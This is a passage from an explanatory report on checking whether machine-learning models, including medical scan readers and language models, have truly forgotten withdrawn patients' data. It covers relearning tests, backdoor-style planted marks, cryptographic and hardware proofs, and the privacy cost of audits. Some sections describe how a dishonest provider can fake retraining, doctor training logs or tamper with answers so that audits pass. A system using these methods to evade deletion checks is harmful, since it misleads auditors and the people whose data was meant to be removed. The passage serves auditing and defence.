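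If an auditor has time for only one kind of test, relearning may be the better choice. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) cites earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning usually recovers at least as much as adversarial prompting. A well-run relearning test that recovers little would therefore give some reassurance that adversarial prompting would also recover little.

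### Asking in another language

A hospital may unlearn a patient's English notes while some of its staff question the model in Hindi. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, studied this with a five-language version of TOFU. They unlearned 20 authors in one language by subtracting the part of the weights associated with the forgotten facts, then measured forget quality in the other languages. The table shows their results for Llama 3, with forget quality above 0.1 counting as a pass.

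| Language of the questions | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.002 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.154 |

Forgetting in English carried over to Spanish and Italian but not to Hindi script, and forgetting in Hindi did not carry over to any of the other languages. Poor translation is unlikely to be the reason, since bilingual reviewers approved 96.5% of the Hindi items they checked. Lizzo and Heck found evidence that a model stores a fact partly in a form shared by all its languages and partly in forms specific to each language. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language-specific part mainly affected that language.

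A failing score shows that the unlearned model differs from the reference model, but not that the facts can be recovered. Damage to the model can also cause a difference. In the same study, gradient ascent left a model with no measurable ability of any kind, and that model still failed, with a forget quality of about 10⁻²². After the English unlearning, Llama 3 had also lost about 30% of its general performance in Hindi script, compared with 3% in English, so some of its failure in Hindi could be due to damage.

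Gupta and colleagues also translated their 40 questions into seven languages and found recovery in only 2.95% of replies. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. They counted a reply as recovery if enough of its words overlapped with the reference answer, which could miss a correct reply in another script if the reference was in English. Asking the model the same questions before unlearning would have shown whether the measure worked. Until someone does this, the low figure is weak evidence that the information can't be recovered. A hospital with multilingual staff should test in the languages they use and have a fluent speaker read the replies.

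### Can a method resist relearning?

Researchers have responded by designing methods that are harder to undo. Zhang and colleagues make larger changes, but only to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten data. With this approach, the gradient ascent method that had scored 75.6 on the novels after four-bit rounding scored 16.4, close to the retrained model's 13.6. However, the results depend heavily on the settings, and in one case the model lost its ability to answer general factual questions.

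*Rethinking Benign Relearning* proposes varying the uniform sentence structure of the forget set, so that unlearning isn't tied to one phrasing. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, a method called FRP had the lowest recovery of any unlearning method in all eight versions of the test that worked. *Cascade* (2026) also aims to limit recovery, and its tests on fictional authors count partial matches as well as exact ones. This is an improvement for personal data, because a nearly correct answer can still harm someone, for example by revealing most of a patient's diagnosis. Hu and colleagues did not count it as a success when their relearned model gave "The Whispering Heart" for a book called "The Whisper of Hearts".

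Some methods only make a model harder to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, and after trying enough training settings, they recovered as much information from the treated model as from the original. Such a method can pass a relearning test without removing anything, so the auditor should first check that the model can still learn unrelated new facts at a normal speed.

A more thorough approach is distillation, in which the provider trains a fresh model with random weights to imitate the unlearned one. The fresh model learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so it has no obvious way to learn a fact that the unlearned model never expresses during this training. This should work well against hidden associations, but less well if the unlearned model still reveals forgotten data under some prompts and the provider happens to use similar ones. Training from random weights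 takes a lot of compute, and a hospital that still has its retain set could redo the fine-tuning instead. Distillation makes more sense for a provider that no longer has its training data.

### Which patients' records can the test check?

Relearning tests suit a text model that has learned particular facts about a person. The best questions are about details that nobody could infer, such as an appointment date or the name of a ward. A patient will usually care more about her diagnosis, but the model may be able to infer it from her medicines, her age and her brother's notes. Deeb and Roger's method needs facts that reveal nothing about one another, and medical records contain few such facts. If the model doesn't recover the unguessable details, the auditor has some reason to think that it has forgotten the diagnosis too, though a diagnosis repeated many times in her notes could be easier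 to recover.

As with membership inference, the control requires repeating the fine-tuning without her notes, so the test is mainly useful for checking a method that the hospital plans to use many times. A control that takes less computation is to ask the unlearned model similar questions about patients who arrived after its training. This shows how often the model guesses correctly, but not how the original training would have affected its ability to learn.

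The test also requires the information the hospital has promised to delete, because someone has to know the correct answers. The patient could supply them, or the auditor could hold a sealed copy until the test is over. Relearning may restore her details to the model, so the auditor should run the test on a separate copy of the model and destroy that copy afterwards.

A relearning test can measure almost nothing about one ordinary scan among the 100,000 used to train a classifier. The classifier can't output the patient's name or the date of her operation. If the auditor trains it on other pneumonia scans, it will probably become more confident about hers, but so will a reference model. Any remaining difference in confidence would be small, and membership inference measures it more directly.

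An unusual scan might be an exception. Suppose a radiologist mistakenly labelled a healthy patient's scan as pneumonia, and the model memorised the error. After unlearning, the model classifies the scan as healthy. If brief training on other scans makes it classify the scan as pneumonia again, while reference models given the same training still classify it as healthy, the model has probably retained some information from the patient's record.

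## Can an outsider check the claim without trusting the provider?

An outsider can sometimes catch a provider that lies about having removed a record, but can rarely confirm that a provider has told the truth. The tests described so far depend on the hospital giving the auditor honest answers from the model it really uses. A dishonest provider may only pretend to remove the record, because retraining costs money and removing data can make a model less accurate. How much an outsider can check depends mostly on whether the provider lets them see only the model's answers, its internal workings, or the training run itself.

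### Marks that users plant before training

With access to answers alone, the strongest check requires preparation. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method, since known as Athena, that adapts a technique from backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone slips altered examples into the training data so that the model gives a chosen answer whenever it sees a certain pattern. Here the users do this to their own data:

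1. Before handing over her pictures, a user picks a secret pattern, such as four particular pixels, and a random label. She adds the pattern to half of her pictures and gives them that label.
2. After training, she sends the model new pictures with the pattern. If it returns her label, the mark has worked.
3. She asks the provider to delete her data.
4. She sends n more marked pictures and counts how often the model still returns her label.

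The count separates two hypotheses. Let q be the chance that a model returns her label if it never trained on her marks, and p the chance if it did. The probability of k successes is then:

Pr[k] = C(n, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of n, and r equals q if the provider deleted her data and p if it didn't. Suppose q is 10%, p is 95% and she sends 30 pictures. She should expect about 3 successes from an honest provider and 28 or 29 from a dishonest one. If she accuses the provider when 10 or more pictures succeed, she will accuse an honest provider less than once in 2,000 tests and almost never miss a dishonest one.

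The table shows how often the marks worked when 5% of users had marked half their data. In the last column, the provider kept the data but used a well-known defence to weaken the marks.

| Data | Provider deleted the data | Provider kept the data | Provider kept the data and used the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.0% | 95.6% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 7.8% | 95.7% | 75.9% |
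| ImageNet photographs | 0.1% | 93.9% | 85.2% |
| News articles | 26.5% | 95.6% | Not applicable |

The defence helped the provider most on handwritten digits. Even there, with 30 pictures and a false accusation rate of one in 1,000, the provider would escape detection only about once in 22,000 tests.

These are averages, and some users did worse. A few users' marks still worked on models that had never trained on their data, probably because someone else had chosen a similar pattern and the same label. Those users would have accused an honest provider. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results. The provider also mustn't know who is asking, or it could answer each suspicious user from a separate model that leaves out only her data.

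### Why the marks don't help most patients

Patients can use this check only if they planted something in their data before training, and none of the hospital's 60 withdrawn patients did. They could hardly have done so anyway. Sommer and colleagues say that a user needs at least a few tens of records, while many patients have one scan. Radiologists, not patients, supply the labels, and it would be a bad idea to let patients put false diagnoses into a model that reads scans.

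Another person's marks might serve as a substitute. If the hospital retrains from scratch, it leaves out every record on its deletion list, marked or not, so the disappearance of one person's marks is some evidence that the other records on the list are gone too. This reasoning fails for approximate methods. *SMS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model's accuracy falls much faster on marked records than on genuine ones. The marks may therefore stop working completely while the user's real data still influences the model.

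Wang and colleagues instead propose putting a secret code, unique to the user, into each genuine record without changing its label. The provider then trains the model to learn the code together with the record. This lets the check test the data that people actually want removed. However, it needs a special training procedure, and Wang and colleagues assume that the provider trains honestly and cheats only when someone asks for deletion. The method also can't help people whose records were used in training without a code.

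Marks may be more useful for testing the hospital's process than for answering one patient. An inspector could add invented patients to the training data, withdraw them, and check whether their marks survive the next update. Sommer and colleagues suggest that an honest provider could similarly use marks to find bugs in its own deletion system. A pass would show that the system worked for the invented patients. If the hospital can't tell them from real ones, it would also be some evidence that the system works for real patients.

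### Honest retraining and its imitation

In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a provider could pass such a check and still keep what it had learned from the withdrawn data. The provider they studied retrains without the withdrawn records, but chooses training batches in which similar retained records replace the missing ones.

On three image datasets, honest retraining passed the planted-record test with a probability of at least 0.998, and this dishonest version passed with a probability of at least 0.997. The dishonest version also passes a check of the training log, even when the verifier allows no error, because every step in the log really happened and none used a withdrawn record.

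This provider gained little from the deception, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. On the withdrawn CIFAR-10 pictures, the original model had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 100%. Honest retraining reduced this to 83.6%, and the better of two dishonest versions scored 83.8%. On handwritten digits, honest retraining lowered the score by only three percentage points, and one dishonest version recovered a little over half of that. The deception was also slightly slower than honest retraining.

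A second method, which alters the log of the original training run, was much faster and kept nearly everything, scoring 100% on the same withdrawn CIFAR-10 pictures. The planted-record test caught this method almost every time, but the altered log could pass a check that tolerated small errors. A hospital that wanted to save money would be more likely to try this method, so a verifier has good reason to keep the permitted error as low as the hardware allows.

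### When the provider controls the answers

For patients who planted nothing in their records, an auditor who sees only the model's answers has to rely on statistics such as accuracy or membership inference, all of which use numbers the provider returns. Zhou and colleagues tested what happens when a provider changes those answers but leaves the model's internal processing of the withdrawn records unchanged.

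They tested such models with an accuracy check, the likelihood-ratio attack, and *TAPE* (2025), which compares a model's outputs before and after unlearning. Across three image datasets, the deception succeeded in 94.2% to 99.6% of audits. The success rate averaged 97.0% when the provider claimed to have removed a whole category, such as one person's face, and 97.7% when it claimed to have removed individual pictures.

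The three checks failed together because the provider could tamper with the evidence for all of them. Combining several statistics therefore adds less protection than it seems to if they all come from the same answers. But the deceptions depended on the provider knowing which records the auditor would ask about. Slightly different scans of the same patient might have been harder to prepare for, but they would also have been a weaker test of whether the model had trained on the original scan.

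Language models have a similar weakness even when the provider unlearns honestly. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) describes a model that reproduces a text word for word after a single prompt, although none of the audits tested flags the text. The prompt contains a trigger that the model learned from other documents. If the text's owner asks for its removal, those documents stay in the retain set, so the leak remains even after unlearning is done correctly. In the opposite case, every membership audit flagged a text that the extraction attacks could not recover.

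### Looking inside the model

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the auditor should look at the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Their check, called RUV, gives each withdrawn record to the original model and to the unlearned one, and measures four changes:

- which of the network's units respond strongly to the record;
- how far the whole list of internal numbers has moved;
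- which other records have the most similar internal numbers;
- how close the record lies to others with the same label, compared with how close records usually lie.

Any update will cause some changes, so RUV takes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records. It then shuffles records between the two groups many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. The provider passes if at least two of the four measurements changed more for the withdrawn records than chance would explain.

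RUV rejected 99.5% of the deceptive submissions for whole categories and 99.8% of those for individual pictures. When the unlearning was real, its overall accuracy was 98.9% for categories and 94.9% for individual pictures. It also usually rejected a model that the provider had trained further on the withdrawn pictures. Such training changes the right records, but in the wrong direction.

These figures count RUV as correct whenever it accepts a model on which the provider ran a recognised unlearning method. RUV accepted one such method, SCRUB, about 95% of the time for individual pictures, but Naderloui and colleagues could identify many strongly memorised pictures after SCRUB. RUV can therefore show that the provider did something to the right records, but the provider may still have done it badly.

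RUV can also miss incomplete removal. When the provider left out only three quarters of the pictures it had promised to remove before retraining, RUV still accepted the result 64.7% of the time. If that rate carried over to the hospital, it could remove 45 of its 60 withdrawn patients, keep the other 15, and pass about two audits in three. The main tests also removed a tenth of the training data at a time, a far larger share than 60 patients in 100,000. All of them used image classifiers, so there is no evidence yet about language models.

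An auditor can use RUV without the weights or the training log. The provider submits the unlearned model, and the auditor runs both versions in software that exposes their internal numbers. The auditor still has to trust that the software reports these numbers accurately, which Zhou and colleagues assume. The auditor also has to trust the provider that the tested model is the one in service, because Zhou and colleagues don't establish how to confirm this.

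An auditor who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, without special testing software, and carry out the membership and relearning tests described earlier. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (Xu, Zhu and Zhou, 2024) proposes another use of the weights that needs no planted marks. When training has gone on long enough, the final weights satisfy certain equations that involve some of the training records. A trusted third party can search for records that would solve these equations, first with the old weights and then with the new ones. If a patient's scan turns up only in the first search, the provider has probably removed it.

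Xu and colleagues designed this check to work even after the provider has trained or trimmed the model further, which can destroy planted marks. They also found that some unlearning methods based on fine-tuning seemed to increase the influence of the records they were supposed to remove. But failure to recover a scan is weak evidence that the model has forgotten it. A successful search may also reconstruct scans of patients who did not withdraw consent, so a hospital could reasonably refuse to let an outsider run one.

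### Proving how the model was trained

The same weights can come from training with or without a given record, so Thudi and colleagues concluded that a provider can give auditable evidence only of the procedure it ran. Cryptography can provide such evidence without showing everyone's records to the verifier.

The basic tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same code. If the hospital publishes a hash of its training data, it can't later swap in a different dataset unnoticed, and it doesn't have to reveal the data. The second tool is a SNARK, a short proof that someone ran a stated program correctly. The verifier can check the proof quickly without repeating the work, and some versions reveal nothing about the private inputs.

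Zhang and colleagues credit Eisenhofer and colleagues with the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning, and with a system that combines SNARKs with hash chains. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so the provider can't quietly rewrite the history. At the hospital, a scheme of this general kind would work as follows:

1. Before training, the hospital publishes a commitment to the training data.
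2. It trains the model, publishes a hash of the weights, and proves that the agreed training program turns the committed data into those weights.
3. When a patient withdraws, it commits to a new dataset and proves that her record isn't in it.
4. It produces new weights and proves that they came from running the agreed program on the new dataset.
5. The patient, or someone acting for her, checks the proofs.

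If all the proofs are valid, the hospital has shown that it ran the stated procedure on the stated data. But a proof that it ran gradient ascent, for example, doesn't show how much of her influence gradient ascent removed. Proofs are therefore most valuable when the procedure is retraining or a certified method.

The main practical obstacle is computing time. Suppose the hospital's network has 1.5 million weights and uses each one once per scan. Learning from a scan takes roughly three multiplications per weight, one to calculate the answer and two to work out the adjustments. Training on 100,000 scans, 50 times each, takes 22.5 trillion multiplications, and the proof has to cover all of them. Software that could prove a million multiplications a second would need about 260 days. Real image networks reuse each weight many times per scan, which adds to the work, while proof methods built for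 neural networks reduce it. On figures like these, the hospital could prove the training of a small final layer far more easily than that of its whole scan model, and proving a large language model's training would be harder still.

A valid proof can also leave out how the training batches were chosen. The imitation of honest retraining that Zhang and colleagues studied would pass, because the provider really ran every step on data that excluded the withdrawn records. The proof would have to cover the choice of batches too, for instance by requiring the hospital to pick them with random numbers it can't control.

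Undeclared copies are harder to deal with. The hospital proves only that a particular file isn't in the committed dataset. If someone changes a single pixel of the patient's scan, the altered file has a completely different hash, so it could be in the dataset while the proof that the original is absent remains valid. The hospital might also have a second copy under an old patient number, or the summary of her illness in her brother's notes. It could overlook such copies or make them on purpose. The proofs also cover only the hospital's declared models. They don't rule out another model in a research department, or show that the scanner room is using the new weights. Somebody still has to go to the hospital and compare its declarations with its files and systems.

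### Letting a chip vouch for the run

Secure hardware replaces the mathematical proof with a signed statement from a chip. The provider loads the training program into an enclave, a protected part of the processor that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip calculates a hash of the program, runs the program, and signs a statement that it took these inputs and produced this output. The signing key is built into the chip, so an outsider can check that the statement came from a genuine chip. According to Zhang and colleagues, Weng and colleagues used Intel's version, SGX, to build a system for verifying unlearning.

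This should be much quicker than a SNARK, since the chip only has to do the training and sign the result, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. Sommer and colleagues mention frequent attacks on the security of such systems, along with the computing overhead and the need for trusted parties. The hospital also has physical possession of the machine, which is a problem if the hospital is under suspicion. Renting the enclave from a cloud company would help, provided the company and the hospital don't collude. Undeclared copies remain just as much of a problem, because the chip's signature covers only the files the hospital gives it.

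Hardware seems the more realistic of the two options for the hospital, at least for a model the size of its scan reader. A patient would then rely on the chip to check the training run and on human inspectors to check the list of files.

### What an auditor learns about the patients who stayed

Checks that rely on a model's answers can also expose people who never withdrew. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) proved that for some models, such checks come with this exposure. They consider a provider that may do only part of the unlearning, and an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the people whose data remains.

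Suppose several of the 60 withdrawn patients had the same rare disease. An auditor checking whether the hospital has removed their influence will ask the model about scans that show this disease. The answers also depend on whether another patient with the disease is still in the training data, so the auditor learns something about that patient too.

For a given remaining patient, the theorem states:

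β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′) − small terms

κ = (|ρ| / (1 − η)) × (size of her effect / size of the withdrawn group's effect)

- α is the chance that a dishonest provider passes the audit.
- α′ is the chance that an honest provider fails it.
- β is the auditor's advantage in telling whether her record is in the retain set, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for certainty.
- η is the share of the unlearning update that the provider carried out, from 0 for nothing to just under 1.
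- ρ measures how closely the direction of her effect on the weights matches that of the withdrawn group's effect, from −1 to 1.

The small terms shrink as the dataset grows, if the number of questions stays fixed. If κ is 0.2 and both error rates are 5%, β is at least about 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the auditor's best test would flag her at least 18 percentage points more often if her record is in the retain set than if it isn't. Tang and colleagues found roughly this value of κ for the most exposed people in logistic regression simulations where up to a tenth of the data was withdrawn. Most people's effects barely matched the withdrawn group's, so the minimum leak the theorem guarantees for them is close to zero.

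A nearly honest provider is the hardest to audit. If it carries out 90% of the update, the auditor has to detect the small part it skipped, which requires answers so precise that they reveal more about everyone else. In one simulation of this case, κ was 2.96. An audit that never erred about this provider would have let the auditor determine with certainty whether one particular person's record was in the data.

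The theorem covers convex models and questions that the auditor chooses without a particular remaining patient in mind. There is no proof for neural networks, but experiments with shopping records and CIFAR-10 photographs showed the same pattern. Asking more questions made the audit more accurate but also revealed more about the retained records.

Adding noise to the answers doesn't improve the trade-off, because the auditor can ask more questions and average the noise away. Larger batches of withdrawals do improve it. In the simulations, κ was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records withdrawn. On that basis, auditing 60 patients together would reduce κ nearly eightfold compared with auditing one.

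The theorem matters most for a model that few people can use. The auditor learns only from the model's answers, so any user who gets the same answers could learn the same things. If a model already gives the public full probabilities, an audit exposes little more. The hospital's scan reader is private, so opening it to an auditor would create a new risk.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

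Many of the checks compare the model before and after unlearning, which creates a privacy problem. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who withdraws their own data, then queries both versions to try to infer information about other people in the training data.

They prove that having both versions reveals more about who is in the retain set than having one, exactly when unlearning changes the model's behaviour differently for people who are in the retain set and people who were never in the data. In their tests on image classifiers it did. A network has memorised the retained records to some degree, so its confidence in them stays steady when other data go. It has no such support for records it never saw, and its confidence in those moves more. The attack measures:

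Δ = confidence after unlearning − confidence before

Suppose an update changes the hospital model's confidence from 97% to 96.8% on one person's scan and from 85% to 78% on another's. The first person is more likely to be in the training data. The attack calculates a likelihood ratio from such changes.

In Xue and colleagues' example, the provider removed 5% of the training data. Removing 60 patients from 100,000 would normally cause smaller changes, and honest training runs differ by chance anyway, so this attack may be less effective at the hospital. It would be more worrying for a small study of one disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

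The same comparison can also expose the people who left, because an attacker with both versions may be able to tell who withdrew, who stayed and who was never in the data. A provider can reduce the leak by returning a diagnosis without its probability, or by training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step. Differential privacy also helps, but these protections tend to reduce accuracy or usefulness somewhat.

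Approximate unlearning can undo some of that protection. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) set separate privacy criteria for removed and retained records, and found that most existing methods didn't protect these records adequately. Tang and colleagues add that unlearning without differential privacy can weaken the guarantee for retained records even if the provider trained the original model with differential privacy.

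An outsider may be able to tell that a provider has removed something from a language model without seeing the old version. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* that unlearning leaves detectable traces in a model's answers and in its internal numbers. An auditor might welcome such a trace as a sign that the provider did some work, but the patient might be unhappy if it draws attention to the subject she wanted the model to forget.

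### Giving the auditor more access than the public

A provider can ease this conflict by showing the auditor things that it doesn't show anyone else. Tiwary and colleagues build their approach on this difference. The party doing the audit has both the original and the unlearned model, while the public can query only the system in service. For each withdrawn text, the audit calculates:

gap = average over the tokens of log(p_original / p_unlearned)

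If the original model gave each token in a sentence about a patient's diagnosis a probability of 0.5, and the unlearned model gives each one 0.005, the gap is log 100, about 4.6. Retained texts should have a gap near zero. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen withdrawn text has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means every withdrawn text has a larger gap than every retained one.

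Three of the eleven unlearning methods usually scored below 0.95. Tiwary and colleagues trained the unlearned models from these three methods further, until the average gap on withdrawn texts approached a target of 6, at which each token is about 400 times less likely than before. The three methods' scores then rose by more than 0.3. The output filter described earlier hides the difference from the public.

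Separating access is a good idea, but this evidence wouldn't satisfy someone who distrusts the provider, because the provider calculates the gap itself and has trained the model to make it large. A reference model wouldn't always show such a gap, since it would still assign a fairly high probability to the stock phrases in a withdrawn note. Lowering that probability by a factor of 400 makes the model less like the reference model. The filter also keeps the original model in service.

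The same separation would be more convincing if an independent auditor used it. The hospital would give the auditor both versions of the model, including the weights, and the training log inside a secure room or computing platform, much as biobanks now let researchers work on records without taking them away. The auditor would choose the tests after the hospital had committed to the new weights, so that the hospital couldn't tailor the model to them. The auditor would release only the verdict, and the public would have access only to the new model.

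The auditor could still learn about patients whose data was retained, so the hospital would need a contract or a legal duty of confidentiality to restrain the auditor. Tang and colleagues think a full solution would combine differential privacy in training and unlearning with cryptographic proof that the provider ran both. They consider it an open problem to design a check that catches dishonest providers, resists forgery and reveals nothing about the retained data.

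The audit also requires the hospital to keep the old model, which was trained on the withdrawn patients' data, until the auditor has finished. The hospital should then destroy it, but the auditor cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

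## How well does forgetting work on medical models?

In tests on prostate scans, chest X-rays, intensive-care records and patient notes, fast unlearning methods usually left a detectable trace of the withdrawn data, made the model worse for other people, or both. Retraining mostly avoided these problems, but it can still harm the remaining patients if the people who leave have something in common.

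### When a hospital leaves a shared model

Hospitals that can't pool their scans can train one model together through federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy on its own data and sends the weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. If a hospital leaves, the others have to remove its contribution from the shared weights.

Fraboni, Innocenti and colleagues tested forgetting on a model that outlines the prostate in MRI scans (*Validation of Federated Unlearning on Collaborative Prostate Segmentation*, 2023). They divided 266 public scans among four simulated hospitals, then withdrew the 23 scans from the only hospital that used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed inside the patient's rectum that changes how the scan looks. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided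 by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 100.

| Method | Withdrawn hospital's training scans | New scans from the other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 62.2 | 84.7 |
| Fine-tuning on the other hospitals' data | 84.5 | 85.0 |
| Gradient ascent, within limits | 83.5 | 85.1 |
| Subtracting the hospital's past updates | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| FedEraser, a shortened retraining that reuses old updates | 60.5 | 84.6 |
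| Returning to an earlier version, adding noise and training again | 58.3 | 84.6 |

The original model scored 96.3 on the withdrawn scans. Fine-tuning left the score 22 points above the reference model's, a result that Porter and colleagues call a failure to honour the withdrawal. The last two methods came close to matching retraining in about half as many rounds.

The 22 points show that the model had not forgotten the hospital, but they are weaker evidence about its individual patients. Before the withdrawal, the model scored 81.8 on scans from the same hospital that it had not trained on. Most of what the model kept after fine-tuning may therefore be a general ability to read coil scans. If only one patient had left, the reference model would have kept that ability too, and the Dice score would hardly have changed.

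*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve methods on sixteen datasets and found that, across much of medical imaging, accuracy can't show whether a model has forgotten a hospital's data, because removing that data barely affects accuracy when other hospitals have similar patients. On one set of polyp images, gradient ascent gave a Dice score of 55.1 on the withdrawn images, almost the same as the 55.7 from retraining. But a membership test calibrated against retrained models scored 0.769, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

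The same kind of test gave much lower scores on blood-cell images. Four methods, including FedEraser, scored between 0.546 and 0.572. Two other methods, which Chen and Shu consider equivalent to retraining, scored 0.455 and 0.461. An attacker who reversed every guess against these two would do nearly as well as against the first four. On three other image sets, every score was within 0.02 of what random guessing would give.

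They also removed whole categories of image and then briefly trained the models on the forgotten images. After three passes through the data, even the retrained models, which had never seen the category, could recognize it. Without a retrained model for comparison, a relearning test would therefore have wrongly failed a hospital that had removed the data.

### Forgetting scans and reports together

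In *Forget-MI*, Hardan, Taratynova and colleagues removed all of a patient's studies at once, which is closer to what happens when one person withdraws consent. They used 6,742 chest X-rays and the accompanying reports from 1,663 patients. Their model uses both to grade fluid in the lungs on a four-stage scale.

Forget-MI trains the model further. For withdrawn patients, it pushes the model's internal representations of the image, the report and the two combined away from those the original model produced for slightly noisy copies of the same data. For retained patients, it keeps the representations close to the original model's.

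The table compares Forget-MI with retraining. The membership score comes from a simple classifier that uses the size of the model's error. The original model scored 1, meaning the classifier recognised all the withdrawn data. F1 measures accuracy on new patients, giving every stage equal weight. The original model's F1 was 0.388.

| Data removed | Membership, retrained | Membership, Forget-MI | F1, retrained | F1, Forget-MI |
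|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.571 | 0.362 | 0.250 |
| 6% | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.427 | 0.270 |
| 10% | 0.190 | 0.810 | 0.382 | 0.252 |

The retrained models' training data excluded the withdrawn patients, so their membership scores should have been similar. Instead they ranged from 0 to 0.769, which makes the test unreliable. All but one of the published scores are multiples of 1/7, 1/13 or 1/21, depending on the size of the forget set. This suggests that the classifier was run on only 7, 13 or 21 batches, in which case a single batch could change the score by up to 14 percentage points.

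The loss of accuracy is clearer. Forget-MI lowered F1 by roughly a third, which Hardan and colleagues attribute to worse results on stages with few examples. The rarest stage, alveolar oedema, is also the most severe. Forget-MI took up to 5 hours and retraining up to 14, so a hospital with a model of this size would do better to retrain and wait the extra nine hours.

### What the remaining patients lose

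Wu, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI*, worked with a larger model that answers questions about X-rays. They fine-tuned it on the images and reports of 64 patients, grouped into eight invented hospitals, then removed two of the hospitals. Their own method, CHIP, finds how the model's internal numbers for withdrawn records differ from those for comparable retained records and removes those differences from the weights.

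On a scale of 0 to 100, the original model's written answers scored about 98 for both withdrawn and retained records. Retraining lowered the score to 19.1 on withdrawn records and kept it at 97.6 on retained ones. CHIP forgot more than the other approximate methods but still scored 38.6 on withdrawn records and only 53.2 on retained ones. Wu and colleagues tuned every approximate method to score about 45 to 60 on retained records, so gentler settings would have raised the retained scores but led to less forgetting.

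A lower score on retained records partly means that the model has forgotten other patients' notes, which needn't harm anyone's care. On unrelated medical questions, CHIP scored 57.5 after removing the hospitals' data, compared with 60.3 for the original model. But when the researchers removed the data of a quarter of the patients instead, the score on these questions fell from 57.7 to 36.3, which could affect every patient whose doctor uses the model.

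In *AMNESIA*, Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in an eight-billion-weight language model trained on 8,820 patient notes. When they tried to remove randomly chosen patients, two of the four methods preserved what the model knew about the other patients but made it forget almost nothing. A third made the model repeat the same words. The fourth, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training, worked on familiar questions until the forget set reached 20% of patients, when the model also began repeating words. The study's forgetting score is higher when answers differ from the correct ones, so a broken model can score very well.

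### Does forgetting make a model less fair?

An average can hide a loss that falls mainly on one group. Chen, Thakur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mitigating algorithmic unfairness arising from forgetfulness of medical records*, using health records from British emergency departments and American intensive-care units. They removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the training records at random, with five existing methods and one of their own.

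One of their measures is the spread, or standard deviation, of detection rates across ethnic groups. If a model detects 80% of cases in one group and 90% in another, the spread is 0.05. The first number in each cell of the table is this spread after removing 10% of the records. The second is the AUROC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher risk score than a random patient without it.

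| Task | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | Fair unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Oxford | 0.060 / 0.880 | 0.054 / 0.875 | 0.066 / 0.839 | 0.046 / 0.862 |
| COVID-19, Portsmouth | 0.087 / 0.856 | 0.112 / 0.855 | 0.148 / 0.808 | 0.055 / 0.830 |
| Shock, American hospitals | 0.070 / 0.862 | 0.074 / 0.856 | 0.097 / 0.749 | 0.048 / 0.801 |
| Death in hospital, Boston | 0.043 / 0.870 | 0.043 / 0.856 | 0.048 / 0.791 | 0.032 / 0.824 |

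In most tests, the existing methods widened the differences, but the effect was much smaller when fewer people withdrew. In Oxford, removing 1% of records with these methods gave spreads of 0.057 to 0.064, compared with 0.060 originally.

Their fair unlearning method calculates three gradients, which are directions for changing the weights. One makes the model worse on the forget set and another keeps it accurate on the retain set. The third makes its predictions more alike for patients who have the same outcome but belong to different groups. The method then removes any part of the forgetting gradient that lies along the other two:

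g_new = g_forget − (g_forget · v₁)v₁ − (g_forget · v₂)v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the accuracy and fairness gradients. If they lie along the first two axes and g_forget is (2, −1, 5), then g_new is (0, 0, 5). The model is then updated using a combination of g_new and the accuracy and fairness gradients, so forgetting interferes less with the other two aims.

The method reduced the spread below the retrained model's in all four rows. But the retrained model had no fairness objective, and adding one might have narrowed its spread. Fair unlearning was also less accurate than retraining, with the AUROC for shock falling from 0.862 to 0.801. Some of the narrower spread might come from worse predictions for the groups that had the most accurate predictions before.

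After removing 1% of the records, forgetting was also poor. A simple membership attack scored 0.746 on the unlearned model in Oxford and 0.521 on the retrained one. After removing 10%, the two scores were almost equal. Chen and colleagues suggest that a small removal leaves most of the model's knowledge in place. However, they removed the records 1% at a time, so the 10% model had been through ten rounds of unlearning and had lost more accuracy. A hospital with few withdrawals is closer to the 1% case, where the model is more accurate but traces of the removed records are easier to detect.

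### When people with something in common leave

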